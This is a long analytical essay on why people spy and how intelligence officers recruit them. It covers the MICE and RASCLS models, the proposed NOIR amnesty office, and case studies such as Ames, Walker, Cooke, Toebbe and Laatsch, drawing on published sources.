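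Colin Marsh, a fictional radar engineer, takes criticism badly, and an earlier employer reprimanded him for keeping work files at home. These are his predispositions, and neither is serious enough to keep him from holding a clearance. Six years later his company gives the promotion he expected to a younger colleague, and his marriage ends, leaving him with legal bills. Under these stressors, he starts shouting at his manager, working alone late at night and asking for files on a project that isn't his.

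The manager is tired of the arguments, so she moves Marsh to another team without telling the security office. Marsh concludes that the company has no use for him and that nobody is watching. He now starts to think for the first time about what he could take and who might want it, which is the beginning of a crime script. A frank talk about the promotion or some help with the bills might have stopped him earlier. Most engineers in his position would have looked for another job.

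The path has no separate step for a handler, although its predispositions include risky social contacts. Suppose Marsh makes a new friend after his divorce, who listens patiently and agrees that the company has treated him badly. The friend is doing what Marsh's manager should have done, but for a different purpose, and the company's records would not show it.

Analysts like the critical path because it matches their experience of real cases. But it is easy to fit to a case afterwards, because a new stressor or a bad decision by management can come at almost any point. Wilder warns that case studies are prone to this kind of hindsight and can put too much of the blame on the individual. Screening for personal traits also produces false alarms. It misses some spies too, as Carson Eoyang pointed out in 1994, according to Charney and Irvin. These models are more useful for deciding which employees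 need help than for deciding which ones to suspect.

### A safe way to confess

Some of Slammer's subjects had thought about turning themselves in but didn't know how, and even asking seemed too dangerous. The team suggested that the intelligence agencies consider a procedure to make it easier for spies to come forward.

Kampiles's case shows what could happen without one. After selling the manual, he told a former CIA colleague that he had been meeting a Soviet official, and he described the meetings in a letter when the colleague asked him to. He didn't admit to handing anything over, but he offered to discuss the experience in full, which is very close to the negotiating that Slammer's team described. He had imagined that the CIA might be impressed and use him against Moscow. Instead, the letter led to an FBI investigation and a 40-year sentence. Anyone in a similar position who heard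 about the case would have learned to keep quiet.

Charney has turned the suggestion into a detailed proposal for a National Office for Intelligence Reconciliation, or NOIR. A spy who came forward would not go to prison. He would lose whatever he had earned from spying, pay heavy fines and accept monitoring of his finances for life, and he might have to move and take a new identity. The office would be away from agency headquarters so that his colleagues wouldn't find out. NOIR's *The Challenges and a New Solution* limits the offer to spies the authorities have not yet identified. A spy can't be sure he qualifies, because he can't be sure whether the FBI already knows about him.

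Stein found strong opposition among former officials. Mike Rochford, a retired FBI spy catcher, called the idea "totally absurd" in a country governed by law. Kevin Hulbert, a former CIA officer, compared it to offering serial killers an amnesty if they agreed to stop, and pointed to the ten CIA sources whose deaths he blamed on Aldrich Ames. On this view, letting such a spy avoid prison would be wrong even if the offer worked.

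An anonymous former counterintelligence official made the more practical objection that more people might try spying if they knew they could sell secrets for a while and then walk away. Nicholson's case gives this some support. He had noticed how long and how profitably Ames spied before being arrested, and he thought he could do better. A man who calculates like that might well see a guaranteed exit as an advantage. Someone with the tunnel vision Wilder describes probably wouldn't think about exits, but long prison sentences wouldn't deter him much either.

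Charney responds that penalties for everyone else should stay the same or become harsher. The NOIR website compares these penalties to sheepdogs, which drive the flock toward the pen by frightening it from every other side. Frank Figliuzzi, a former head of FBI counterintelligence, told Stein that he disliked the idea at first but that Charney had answered nearly all his objections. Figliuzzi thought it would work best for the most damaging spies, such as Ames and Hanssen, who had misgivings and stopped for a time. Other intelligence veterans doubted that it would attract anyone who spied out of conviction.

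The proposal would also weaken a handler's control over a source. A source who wants to stop fears exposure by his handler as well as arrest, and a reliable way to come forward would make the handler's threat less frightening. Nobody knows how many sources would use this option.

The spies interviewed for Slammer suggested that security briefings should admit that espionage can seem reasonable to the person considering it, and explain that what seems glamorous at first later becomes threatening. Figliuzzi likewise thought briefings said far too little about how miserable spies become once they can't get out. Agencies could tell their employees this without promising leniency.

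## How recruiters explain why people spy: the MICE model and its critics

Intelligence officers have to judge people's motives before recruiting them, unlike convicted spies, who explain their own motives after the event. Officers need to decide whom to approach and what to offer, so their explanations are biased toward motives they can use. But their manuals and memoirs also show what handlers were trying to do, which court papers and prison interviews rarely reveal.

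Most of the published doctrine is American and concerns the recruitment of foreigners. The little Soviet doctrine that is public looks similar. The Interpreter's *Notes on Recruitment of Agents' Networks* summarizes a KGB training manual in which the ideal prospect is a foreign ministry official who can see coded telegrams and has doubts about capitalism. Another good prospect is someone whose debts the service could pay off.

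### Wartime advice

The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's wartime forerunner, taught its officers little about recruiting. Randy Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), published in the CIA's journal, reports that only two of the fifty lessons in the advanced course covered recruiting and handling, and none in the preliminary course did. Trainees did get a list of suggestions, which ended, in capitals, with "Do not try to buy people." They were to find out all they could about a man before approaching him and suit the appeal to him, for example by using religious arguments with a priest. They were also to hint rather than ask, let him make the first concrete proposal, and keep a way out in case he refused.

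The Office of Strategic Services' *Secret Intelligence Field Manual* (1944) has a milder version of the same rule. The OSS wanted officers to look for patriotic motives where they could, and sources to regard any pay as a reward for their services rather than the reason for them. If a source did want money, the officer should agree on a rate and stick to it. Some sources worked better on a small retainer with extra pay for results, though they might also invent reports to earn the extra. Officers should also be patient when a proven source had nothing to report, and help him and his family if he got into trouble.

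This advice suited the war, when people in occupied countries often already wanted the Germans gone and, as the Axis began to lose, their neighbors expected them to show that they had resisted. In the Cold War, the people worth recruiting were officials of communist governments, who had careers to lose and no occupying army to resist. Burkett writes that the warning against buying people lost much of its force during this period. Moscow also came to rely more on money. In November 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, later the head of the KGB, told officers in the field to make "bolder use of material incentives," according to The Moscow Times' *The Spy Plot Thickens*.

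### The four letters of MICE

It is not clear who coined MICE. Charney and Irvin trace it to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States, though they think the idea was probably familiar before then. Petkus (2010), in *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations*, cites a writer who calls it a KGB acronym, which would fit with its appearance in Levchenko's memoir. ChinaFile credits the FBI.

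The M stands for money, or what it can buy. Pyotr Popov, a lieutenant colonel in Soviet military intelligence, sold secrets to the Americans in Vienna in 1953 to support both a wife and a mistress. The I stands for ideology. Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, spied for the Soviet Union for decades without pay because he believed in its cause.

C is for compromise, or coercion, where a service uses something the person needs to hide. Petkus mentions a Russian diplomat the FBI could recruit because of his illegal dealings in vodka. E is for ego, and sometimes for excitement. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and Britain's MI6 in the early 1960s, asked his handlers for a general's commission in the US Army and wanted them to photograph him in an American uniform.

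CIA training discourages coercion, mainly for practical reasons. A source who spies under threat is often angry and does just enough to avoid punishment. Charney and Irvin add that he wants to escape rather than please his handler, and will probably try to when he can. The FBI can manage coerced sources more easily because it works at home and can offer a real choice between cooperation and jail. A CIA officer abroad may be breaking local law just by meeting the source, and the source has more chances there to betray or attack the officer.

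Recruiters disagree about which MICE motive matters most. In Crime Library's *Boris Solomatin Interview*, Solomatin, a KGB general, said that treason "is always for the money," though he allowed one exception, an American who believed in the Soviet system. William Webster, when he ran the CIA, told a reporter that he knew of no traitor since 1986 who had wanted anything but money. But John Sipher, a former CIA officer, says that the Russians he handled spied mostly out of conviction. These men were all generalizing from the cases they knew, and they had some reason to think better of their own sources than of the other side's, as Solomatin admitted when he said that both sides "see what they want to see."

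### The recruitment cycle

A motive is only useful to an officer who has found the person and knows what to do next. The CIA teaches this work as a cycle of six stages:

1. **Spotting:** finding people who could supply the information that analysts or policymakers need.
2. **Assessing:** checking whether a person really has access to it, and starting to work out his motives, weaknesses and suitability.
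3. **Developing:** building a relationship, in order to learn more about him and see how he responds to small requests.
4. **Recruiting:** asking him to spy and getting his agreement.
5. **Handling:** training him, telling him what to collect, and questioning him about what he has found.
6. **Handover or ending:** passing him to another officer, or breaking off contact.

MICE is most useful in the second and third stages, when the officer is deciding what might persuade a particular person. But the whole cycle assumes that the officer seeks out the person. When someone volunteers instead, as Petkus points out, the officer has to consider whether the other side sent him.

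The last stage, handing the source to a new officer, can undo some of the earlier work. Marc Polymeropoulos, who spent 26 years at the CIA, writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* that sources often have second thoughts when the officer who recruited them moves on. One of his own sources told him, "really I am spying for you, not the US government." The attachment that had helped to recruit this source also made him harder to hand over.

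### Burkett's alternative

Burkett's main complaint about MICE is that it describes weaknesses that might lead someone to start spying, but not what keeps him spying for decades. An officer passed over for promotion may want revenge, and a handler can flatter him and give him a chance to take it. That motive does much less to explain why he would still be taking risks fifteen years later.

Burkett also thinks MICE makes handlers worse at their job, because an officer who believes that a source spies only for money will try to control him with money. He quotes Christopher Felix, a postwar operations officer, who had often seen American handlers cut off a source's pay to discipline him. Felix thought this turned the source into a "mere pensioner," whose information was often unreliable. Money can give a handler some control, though. Elyesa Bazna, valet to the British ambassador in Turkey, sold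 his employer's secrets to Germany in the Second World War, and his German handler found that slowly counting out the cash gave him "a certain power" over Bazna.

Burkett would rather ask how much influence a handler has. Signs of influence include whether the source will say where he gets his information, whether he admits when he doesn't know something, whether he puts some subjects off limits, and how closely he follows safety instructions. A source can depend entirely on his handler's money and still do badly on all of these.

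To explain influence, Burkett drew on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's 1984 book *Influence*. It describes six mental shortcuts that usually help people get along but that salespeople and con artists can exploit. Burkett's colleague Steve Kleinman arranged the shortcuts' initials into the acronym RASCLS.

| Principle | What people tend to do | How a handler may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | Return favors and concessions | Helps early on with a visa or some minor problem |
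| Authority | Defer to rank and expertise | Seems to have a powerful organization behind him |
| Scarcity | Want what they may soon lose | Presents spying as a brief chance to act on stated beliefs |
| Commitment and consistency | Stay in line with what they have said or done | Builds on small agreements |
| Liking | Say yes to people who resemble and praise them | Becomes a friend, then a confidant |
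| Social proof | Copy others when unsure what to do | Mentions people who made the same choice |

Much of this was already part of the job. CIA instructors taught trainees to always bring food and drink to a meeting but seldom explained why. Burkett attributes the practice to reciprocation, which also applies to concessions. A Boy Scout once asked Cialdini to buy a five-dollar circus ticket. When Cialdini declined, the boy offered him chocolate bars at a dollar each. Cialdini says he doesn't like chocolate, but he bought two because the boy seemed to have made a concession and he felt he should make one too. Burkett suggests that a handler can make the first task seem smaller by proposing a larger one beforehand.

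Burkett illustrates commitment with the treatment of American airmen whom the Chinese and North Koreans captured in the Korean War. Interrogators first got a prisoner to admit that life in the United States wasn't perfect, then had him write this down, expand on it and defend it. Some of these men eventually claimed on film to have dropped germ bombs, and for a time believed it. Burkett says the interrogators did this without threats or torture, which is hard to accept as a full description of men held captive by an enemy. In espionage, a recruiter might start by asking for an internal telephone directory. Once a person has handed over something that isn't public, he has a reason to see himself as someone who shares information.

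Burkett returns to Popov to show what MICE leaves out. Popov wanted money, but his CIA handler, George Kisevalter, also reminded him strongly of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime. Kisevalter helped him look competent at his intelligence job in Vienna and encouraged his belief that the Soviet state had betrayed Russia's peasants. Burkett counts these as examples of liking, authority, reciprocation and commitment.

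Social proof is the weakest of the six principles here. Someone in a strange town can see which restaurant is full, but a source can't see other sources and has only the handler's word that they exist. Burkett concedes part of this and relies instead on the handler's presence to reassure the source.

### Ames and Cherkashin

Burkett's other main example is Aldrich Ames, who worked on counterintelligence in the CIA's Soviet division. In April 1985 Ames went to the Soviet embassy in Washington to sell some names for $50,000. According to Orleans (2025), in *Beautiful in Another Context*, the people named were pretending to spy for the CIA while working for the KGB, and the CIA already knew this. Ames reasoned that the KGB wouldn't punish its own people and that the CIA would lose little. In remarks reported in The Moscow Times' *Ames Secrets Did Not Harm Security*, he called the sale a "scam"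 and said he had fully intended to stop there.

Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's chief of counterintelligence at the embassy, describes in his memoir *Spy Handler*, which Burkett quotes, how he got far more from Ames than this one sale. Without making threats, he told Ames that the KGB's "one concern" was his security, and that it would "play by any rules you give us." Then he asked how the KGB could protect Ames without knowing who was in a position to inform on him. Ames took out a notepad, wrote down the names of almost every CIA source in the Soviet Union, and said, "Just make sure these people don't find anything out about me."

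Burkett sees the flattery as liking, the partnership to keep Ames safe as authority and reciprocation, and the prospect of steady pay as commitment. Reciprocation is the easiest to see in the conversation, because Cherkashin gave way on everything before he asked for anything. Commitment also fits, since Ames had already sold names and was now adding to the list. Authority is less obvious because Cherkashin offered to take orders from Ames, although he did speak as the expert on keeping Ames alive. Scarcity and social proof don't appear.

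RASCLS also has no letter for fear, which seems to have strongly influenced Ames. Any CIA source inside the KGB might learn about him and report him. Cherkashin only had to connect this existing danger to his request, so that naming the sources looked like a way for Ames to protect himself.

All this depends on Cherkashin's word, and he had reasons to play up his own role. In the Los Angeles Times' *How KGB Kept Ames' Role Secret* (1997), he complained that Kryuchkov had denied him the credit he deserved and that he never became a general. The newspaper warned that it could verify only some of what he and other former KGB officers said.

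Other accounts give Cherkashin a smaller role. In WETA's *DC's Spy Mailboxes* (2024), Ames goes to a second meeting in June unprompted and hands over documents that identify more than ten sources. If he brought those documents with him, he had decided to name sources before anyone asked him to. Orleans dates the betrayal to June 13 and describes it as a sale for $2 million, which makes money seem more important than in Burkett's version. Wilder calls it a calculated decision, because the people Ames named could have alerted the Americans to a spy in the CIA. Wilder's explanation involves the same fear as Cherkashin's, but Ames could have thought of the danger by himself.

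Ames told an interviewer for the National Security Archive that he could have stopped after the $50,000, and that his reason for going on would always be "inexplicable" to him. Elsewhere he described "a much less conscious sort of process." These statements could mean that someone had skillfully persuaded him, or that he didn't want to admit he did it for $2 million.

Cherkashin's concern for Ames's safety was at least partly real. He told the Los Angeles Times that he flew to Moscow to report the case in person because he was afraid a cable might leak. When a senior KGB officer, Vitaly Yurchenko, defected that August, he knew nothing about Ames. But Kryuchkov had the people on the list rounded up so quickly that the CIA could tell something had gone badly wrong. Ames said later that he was "amazed and shocked and scared," and that if he had known, he might have given the names one at a time.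 After his arrest he still spoke of his Russian handlers with respect and gratitude.

Explaining Ames takes most of the motives in MICE. He needed money, but he also told the National Security Archive in its *Interview with Aldrich Ames* that he had lost faith in the CIA's politics and in the value of its spying. Cherkashin later told a journalist that Ames was angry with his superiors and helpless to change anything. In a draft of the journalist's chapter, which appears in Epstein Exposed's *Former KGB Handler Describes Recruitment Tactics for Aldrich Ames* (2025), he says resentment, rather than greed or lust, was the flaw he could most dependably exploit. Cherkashin thought even the money mattered partly because it gave Ames "a sense of worth."

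### How well the two models hold up

MICE has no letter for grievance or for the wish to please someone. In Herbig's counts, disgruntlement and ingratiation were the main motives of 46 of the 209 people, or more than a fifth. Taylor and Snow's four categories in *Cold War Spies* are money, ideology, disgruntlement and ingratiation, with none for compromise or ego. Some instructors add a G for grievance to MICE, as Payne and Mienie (2023) do in *RASCLS vs. Ransomware*, where they teach a version called MICE+G.

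Charney and Irvin note that both motives could count as ego. But they add that money and ideology could too, since people use them to express how they see themselves. Ego would then cover everything except coercion, so it wouldn't help an officer tell one person from another.

The labels are also unreliable. Burkett uses Penkovsky as an example of ideology, Petkus suspects that ideology was a respectable cover for wounded ego, and Payne and Mienie classify him under grievance because he missed a promotion. They disagree even though his case is well documented, so an officer who has met a prospect only a few times will probably do no better.

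RASCLS has a different weakness. Burkett says that decades of experiments support it, and its six principles have been tested many times, but mostly with small requests, such as asking someone to buy a chocolate bar. Burkett cites no controlled test on espionage, and neither do Payne and Mienie, who recommend both models for training people against online fraud. Someone who buys chocolate out of politeness might still refuse to risk prison. The principles might also work better over months of friendship than in a single experiment.

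Successful cases are also weak evidence for RASCLS. Nearly every handler does favors, acts friendly and seems to know what he is doing, so a reader can find most of RASCLS in any recruitment that worked. The same things were presumably present in many that failed. Intelligence agencies could compare successful and failed recruitments in their own files, which would be a much better test than going over the Ames case again. Even that comparison could be skewed, because the officers who wrote the files also chose whom to approach and how hard to try.

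Defenders of MICE can reply that it is only a reminder of what an officer should ask about, so it doesn't have to predict who will spy or explain why a spy continues. Petkus describes it as a mnemonic that doesn't cover every possible motive, and notes that motives often mix. Polymeropoulos still finds it useful, and says that several letters usually applied to each of his cases.

This is a fair answer to the charge that MICE is unscientific, but a weaker one to the charge that the list is incomplete, because a reminder is meant to stop people from forgetting things. RASCLS is also less of a replacement for MICE than Burkett suggests. MICE is about what a person wants, while RASCLS is about how someone else gets him to agree, so an officer could sensibly use both.

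Polymeropoulos's own examples show why he might need to. One officer prayed with a source from a country that didn't allow religion. Another, James Lawler, thought many of his sources saw him as their therapist and looked forward to the next meeting. He said they would ask themselves "how can I please Jim?" and wonder what other secrets they could steal for him. MICE would have helped Lawler work out what his sources wanted when he met them, but later they also wanted his approval.

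## Volunteers, and the friends and relatives they drew in

Officers such as James Lawler sought out sources, but most of the American spies in Herbig's counts volunteered to a foreign service, as Aldrich Ames did. By the time a volunteer reaches an embassy, he already has a motive and has overcome his doubts enough to act. The cases of John Walker, Christopher Cooke, Jonathan Toebbe and Nathan Laatsch show what is left for a handler to do. Walker also acted as a handler himself, recruiting a friend and members of his own family.

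### John Walker and Jerry Whitworth

In late 1967 Walker was a Navy warrant officer who ran a watch in the message center of the Atlantic submarine force in Norfolk, Virginia. He had put his savings into a bar in South Carolina, and it was losing money. He walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington with a list of cipher settings and asked for a regular salary.

Such lists, called key lists, told operators how to set up a cipher machine each day. Anyone who had the list and the machine could read the messages. In January 1968 North Korea captured an American intelligence ship, the *Pueblo*, with cipher machines aboard, and the Soviets very probably examined them. Walker also sold manuals for the machines. He kept spying until 1985, a little under 18 years in all, and relied on other people's access for the last nine because he had left the Navy.

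The KGB didn't have to persuade him to spy. Its officers told him which material they wanted, paid him, and arranged dead drops (hiding places where one person leaves a package for another to collect). For about ten years he dealt with them mainly through drops in the countryside near Washington. After that, an officer also met him in Vienna.

Jerry Whitworth would probably never have gone to an embassy to offer secrets himself. He met Walker around 1970 at the Navy's radio school in San Diego, where both were instructors, and they sailed together on Walker's boat. Walker was already spying but waited about four years before raising the subject with Whitworth.

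By Walker's account, he recruited Whitworth in stages. Over a meal in 1974, he told Whitworth that he had something illegal to discuss, and made him swear secrecy before saying what it was. Then he said that he had been selling classified material for years and that it paid very well. He didn't mention the Soviet Union, and let Whitworth think the material might go to an ally such as Israel, a country Whitworth admired. Whitworth's enlistment was ending, but he reenlisted, trained in satellite communications, and was soon photographing key lists. Walker collected the film, passed it on and brought back Whitworth's share of the money.

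Walker recruited his friend Whitworth under a false flag. Whitworth had to accept that he could sell secrets without being caught, that the buyer was harmless, and that Walker would look after him. A stranger would have struggled to convince him of the first. Social proof is usually weak in espionage, but Whitworth could see that Walker had sold secrets and was doing well. It also helped that Whitworth had promised to keep Walker's secret before he knew what it was.

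Most of this comes from Walker, who testified against Whitworth under a deal that got his own son a lighter sentence. The part about the buyer has some other support. In 1984 an anonymous writer who signed himself "RUS" told the FBI that he had passed cipher material for several years before he learned that it went to the Soviet Union, and that he had regretted it ever since. The FBI later concluded that the writer was Whitworth. RUS offered to expose the ring in return for immunity, and the FBI answered through newspaper advertisements, but he backed out after a few months. Because he wanted immunity, he had reason to make himself look deceived. Whitworth's lawyers used much the same defense at his trial in 1986, but the jury convicted him and the judge sentenced him to 365 years.

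If RUS told the truth, the false flag only had to work at the beginning. Whitworth kept spying for years after he learned who was buying. By then he had committed serious crimes, was used to the money, and could not report Walker without exposing himself.

### Walker's family

Walker adjusted his approach to each relative. His older brother Arthur, a retired Navy officer, owed him money after a business failed. Walker encouraged him to take a job with a defense contractor, and in the early 1980s Arthur gave him documents on Navy ship maintenance. Arthur earned about $12,000 and gave most of it to his brother to repay the debt. Walker's son Michael, who wanted his father's approval, joined the Navy in 1982 and began taking documents the following year. He received about $1,000.

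A professional handler can spend months finding out what a prospect wants or fears. Walker had known these men for years, and Arthur owed him money. Knowing them so well also made him careless about whether they had access to valuable secrets. Arthur's documents had little value, and an intelligence service probably would not have chosen him.

Walker also tried to recruit his daughter Laura when she was a communications operator in the Army, but she turned him down. Herbig's counts don't include refusals like hers, so Walker's success rate in recruiting relatives was lower than the list of convicted family members suggests. Laura didn't report him at the time, and neither did his wife, Barbara, who had known about the spying almost from the start. Barbara called the FBI in November 1984, years after their divorce, and in May 1985 agents followed Walker to a dead drop in Maryland and arrested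 him.

Rings on this scale were unusual. *Decade of the Spy*, a history of American counterintelligence in the 1980s, covers more than 60 people who spied or tried to. It describes most of the new spies as working alone, apart from the rings around Walker and Clyde Conrad.

### Christopher Cooke and the promise of immunity

Cooke entered the Air Force in December 1979 and was 25 when the Pentagon announced the first charge against him, according to a 1981 AP report. By then he was deputy commander of a Titan II missile crew at McConnell Air Force Base in Kansas. The Titan II was the largest American intercontinental missile, and the crew could launch theirs only if the commander and the deputy both turned their keys.

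The Air Force accused him of visiting the Soviet embassy in Washington three times, in December 1980 and May 1981. According to court records that ClearanceJobs quotes, his disclosures included the Titan's design and vulnerabilities, attack options, and "cryptologic procedures." The military reportedly had to change the missiles' targets and codes, as The Christian Science Monitor's *No spy charge to be filed in missile data transfer* noted.

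Cooke's superiors were slow to believe he was a spy. Judge Cook's dissent in *Cooke v. Orser* describes how investigators told Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear missiles and bombers, about his embassy visits in late April. The investigators wanted to cancel his leave, but rescheduling the whole crew was difficult, so the command let him go and asked them to watch him. They lost him, and he went back to the embassy on May 2. The visits seemed to be connected with his political science studies. General Richard Ellis, who headed the command, thought they had either "an oddball" or a serious spy, and knew that spies didn't usually go to the front door. Walker had gone to the front door in 1967, but nobody on the American side knew that in 1981.

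The case then collapsed because of how investigators had got Cooke to talk. They picked him up on May 5 and questioned him for about four days without a lawyer and without advising him of his rights. According to the trial judge's findings, which Judge Fletcher relied on in *Cooke v. Orser* (1982), investigators repeatedly told Cooke that they wanted to measure the damage rather than prosecute him. He signed a 17-page statement that admitted little, then refused to take a polygraph test on it.

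On May 9 the command's chief lawyer, Brigadier General Claude Teagarden, spoke by phone with the military lawyer now representing Cooke. Teagarden conveyed that the Air Force would discharge Cooke without prosecution if he disclosed everything and passed a polygraph, but declined to put this in writing. Teagarden apparently thought the deal covered only the 17-page statement, while Cooke's lawyer and the investigators expected Cooke to admit to much more. Cooke began making these further admissions that evening, and by May 22 the polygraph examiners had concluded that he was telling the truth.

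The command decided to prosecute him anyway. It first argued that he hadn't passed the test, and later that the deal had never covered the new admissions. The trial judge agreed that Cooke had received a promise and relied on it, but held that only Ellis could grant immunity and that Ellis never had. The judge was willing to exclude the confession but let the trial go ahead.

The Court of Military Appeals ordered him to dismiss the charges. Fletcher reasoned that Teagarden and Ellis both had warning of the misunderstanding and said nothing while Cooke kept his side of the bargain. The Air Force couldn't return the information it had gained, so it had to drop the prosecution. Cook objected that a breakdown in communication could not create immunity when the only officer with the power to grant it had never intended to. Civilian prosecutors had not stepped in either. A Justice Department spokesman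 told The Christian Science Monitor that the embassy contacts were "strictly a military matter."

ClearanceJobs gives a different reason for the promise, saying that investigators thought Cooke was a small part of a large spy ring. But the trial judge, who had heard the witnesses, found that Teagarden had no particular reason to think Cooke was hiding anything serious.

Cooke's case shows two risks in any offer of leniency to spies, including offers from the reconciliation office that Charney proposes. An official may make the offer before knowing what the spy has done, and the spy can't be sure that the official has the authority to make it. The Navy took a different approach with Brian Horton, an intelligence specialist it caught in 1982 with nuclear war plans for sale. Horton agreed to plead guilty and received immunity that began after his trial, so investigators could question him about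 the damage for up to six months without risking the conviction. The Naval Investigative Service named this the "Horton Clause." It protects the prosecution, but it would do little to persuade a spy whom nobody suspects to come forward.

### Jonathan Toebbe and Nathan Laatsch

Toebbe and Laatsch looked for a buyer without going near an embassy, and the person who answered each of them worked for the FBI.

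Toebbe was a civilian nuclear engineer in the Navy's reactor program, with a clearance for Restricted Data, the legal category that covers nuclear weapons and reactor designs. According to *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and his wife sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of West Virginia, he mailed a foreign government a package containing a sample of this data and instructions for secretly buying more. The package reached the FBI, and an undercover officer posing as a representative of the foreign government wrote to him by encrypted email for several months.

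Toebbe was wary of a stranger who wanted to choose the meeting place. According to the FBI's affidavit, a payment reassured him, as did a signal displayed at the foreign country's building in Washington, where he could go and see it. The officer sent the payment, $10,000 in cryptocurrency, in June 2021 as a sign of "good faith." Later that month Toebbe hid a memory card in half a peanut butter sandwich and left it at a dead drop. He received $20,000 for the card and then emailed the decryption key. In August he hid a second card in a chewing gum package and received $70,000 for it. The FBI arrested him in October at another drop.

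Toebbe had also become fond of his correspondent. In one message quoted in the affidavit, he imagined that they might one day meet in a café as old friends and laugh about what they had done together. He had never met the correspondent, and almost everything he believed about him was false. The message may have been partly a performance, since Toebbe wanted the payments to continue, but the attachment it expresses resembles that in Robert Hanssen's letters to his Russian handlers.

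Toebbe's wife, Diana, a schoolteacher, kept watch at the dead drops, Snyder reported for West Virginia's public broadcaster. The couple's first plea deals would have given her three years in prison and him up to about 17. The judge rejected the deals after a Navy vice admiral described the harm, according to Courthouse News. Both pleaded guilty again, and he received 19 years and four months. She received 21 years and 10 months, after she had tried to send him letters in jail urging him to clear her.

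Laatsch joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) as a civilian in 2019 and worked on computer systems in its Insider Threat Division, which looks for employees who might be passing secrets to outsiders. In the spring of 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government to offer intelligence reports, writing that he did not share the values of the Trump administration. ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* reports that he attached photos of two of his government identity cards to prove who he was. He had blacked out his name and photograph, but investigators identified him from other details on one of the cards.

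An undercover FBI officer took over the correspondence. Laatsch copied classified material by hand at his desk, and cameras at the agency recorded him folding the pages and stuffing them into his socks. On May 1 he left a thumb drive with nine documents in a park in Arlington, Virginia. He brought up payment only after hearing that the drive had arrived. He wanted citizenship, because he didn't expect the United States to improve in the long term. According to *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia), he was "not opposed to other compensation" but did not need it. The FBI arrested him on May 29 when he delivered more.

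He pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026, and faces up to life in prison at his sentencing in January 2027 (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case*). No foreign government received the documents. The US government has not named the country involved, but ClearanceJobs cites a Washington Post report that it was Germany.

### How much the buyer had to do

All four men decided to spy before they had a handler, so they had to find a foreign government that would take their secrets. That search is the riskiest step for a volunteer, and it exposed Toebbe and Laatsch immediately. Walker and Cooke reached real Soviet officials. Walker then went undetected for years, and Cooke had already passed on secrets by the time investigators questioned him.

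Volunteers have exposed themselves in similar ways for decades while looking for a buyer. In 1984 Robert Cordrey, a Marine instructor, telephoned one embassy after another before a Czechoslovak officer agreed to meet him, and American investigators soon knew about it. In 1981 Stephen Baba, a young Navy officer in San Diego, sent a foreign embassy a sample of classified material with a 12-page letter explaining how to buy more. The package ended up with the Naval Investigative Service, and within days Baba tried to rob a jewelry store. Toebbe's package reached the FBI in much the same way forty years later.

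Laatsch chose a friendly country, and Toebbe apparently did too, since The New York Times later reported that his package had gone to Brazil. A volunteer may feel less guilty about spying for a friendly country than for Russia or China. But a friendly country also has more reason to report the offer to Washington, because accepting it would risk the relationship for someone it doesn't know.

The undercover officers had an easier job than most handlers. They had to answer promptly, seem genuine, and arrange delivery and payment, but neither had to suggest espionage or argue for it. Their success shows that a person who has already decided to spy may trust a correspondent he has never seen, even when his own job involves security. It is much weaker evidence about people who haven't decided, such as Whitworth in 1970. The FBI also ended both operations within months, so they don't show whether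 messages alone would have kept either man spying for ten years.

### Passing secrets and carrying out an act

Walker, Cooke, Toebbe and Laatsch all passed or tried to pass information. Even Cooke, who held one of the two keys to a nuclear missile, gave the Soviets information about it. A handler could in principle want a man in his position to damage the missile instead, refuse an order to launch it, or launch it without an order.

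Foreign services have recruited military officers to hand over weapons or surrender. In 1966 an Iraqi pilot, Munir Redfa, flew his MiG-21 fighter to Israel after Israeli intelligence recruited him and arranged to get his family out of Iraq. In 2023 a Taiwanese court convicted an army colonel, Hsiang Te-en, who had taken monthly payments from China and signed a pledge to surrender if war came. Taiwanese prosecutors also accused a lieutenant colonel, Hsieh Meng-shu, of plotting to fly a Chinook helicopter to a Chinese aircraft carrier for a promised $15 million. The handlers in these three cases did not ask the officers to fire on their own side.

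An act like Redfa's is probably harder to bring about than a sale of documents. Project Slammer's subjects could think of their crime as victimless, but a pilot or a missile officer would see the result immediately. He might also need help. Cooke could copy papers alone but could not have launched a Titan without his commander.

He also could not have worked up to it through the small steps that build commitment in Burkett's account, because flying a fighter across a border is a single act that forces a pilot to leave his old life behind. Hsiang's pledge avoided this difficulty because he didn't have to do anything until a war began. China reportedly paid him the equivalent of about $1,300 a month for the pledge, with no way of knowing whether he would keep it.

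## Gradual recruitment face to face

Unlike the volunteers, who had decided to spy before they met a handler, James Fondren, Gregg Bergersen, Benjamin Bishop and Ana Montes apparently had no plan to pass secrets until a client, a friend or a lover began asking for help. The FBI recorded the three men, but only in the later stages of their cases. The recordings show what the men said at the time, which is better evidence than what a spy remembers in prison. Most of the other evidence comes from agents and prosecutors who were trying to prove a crime.

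### Tai Shen Kuo and James Fondren

Tai Shen Kuo was a Taiwanese-born American who owned a restaurant in Houma, Louisiana, and did business in China. There he met Lin Hong, a Chinese government official, who began to cultivate him as a source of information about the United States. Kuo had no clearance, but he knew people who did. One was Fondren, an Air Force lieutenant colonel with family in Houma, whom Kuo had met there over the holidays in the early 1990s.

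Fondren retired from active duty in 1996 and within two years was working as a national security consultant. Kuo was his first and only client. According to the appeal court's ruling, *United States of America v. James Wilbur Fondren, Jr* (Faber, 2011), Lin heard about the connection and asked Kuo to get "opinion papers" from Fondren on subjects Lin chose. Kuo described Lin to Fondren as a Hong Kong academic who studied North America, because he thought Fondren would be more willing to help someone in Hong Kong than someone in mainland China. But he also told Fondren that Lin was well connected and would pass his ideas on to the central government in Beijing.

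In 1999 Lin paid for Fondren to visit China and met him there, still without revealing who he was. Afterwards Lin sometimes emailed his requests to Fondren directly. Lin also wanted documents, and Kuo testified that the more confidential or sensitive a document looked, the more Fondren earned for it. Fondren could tell from the payments what his customer valued, so nobody had to ask him for secrets outright.

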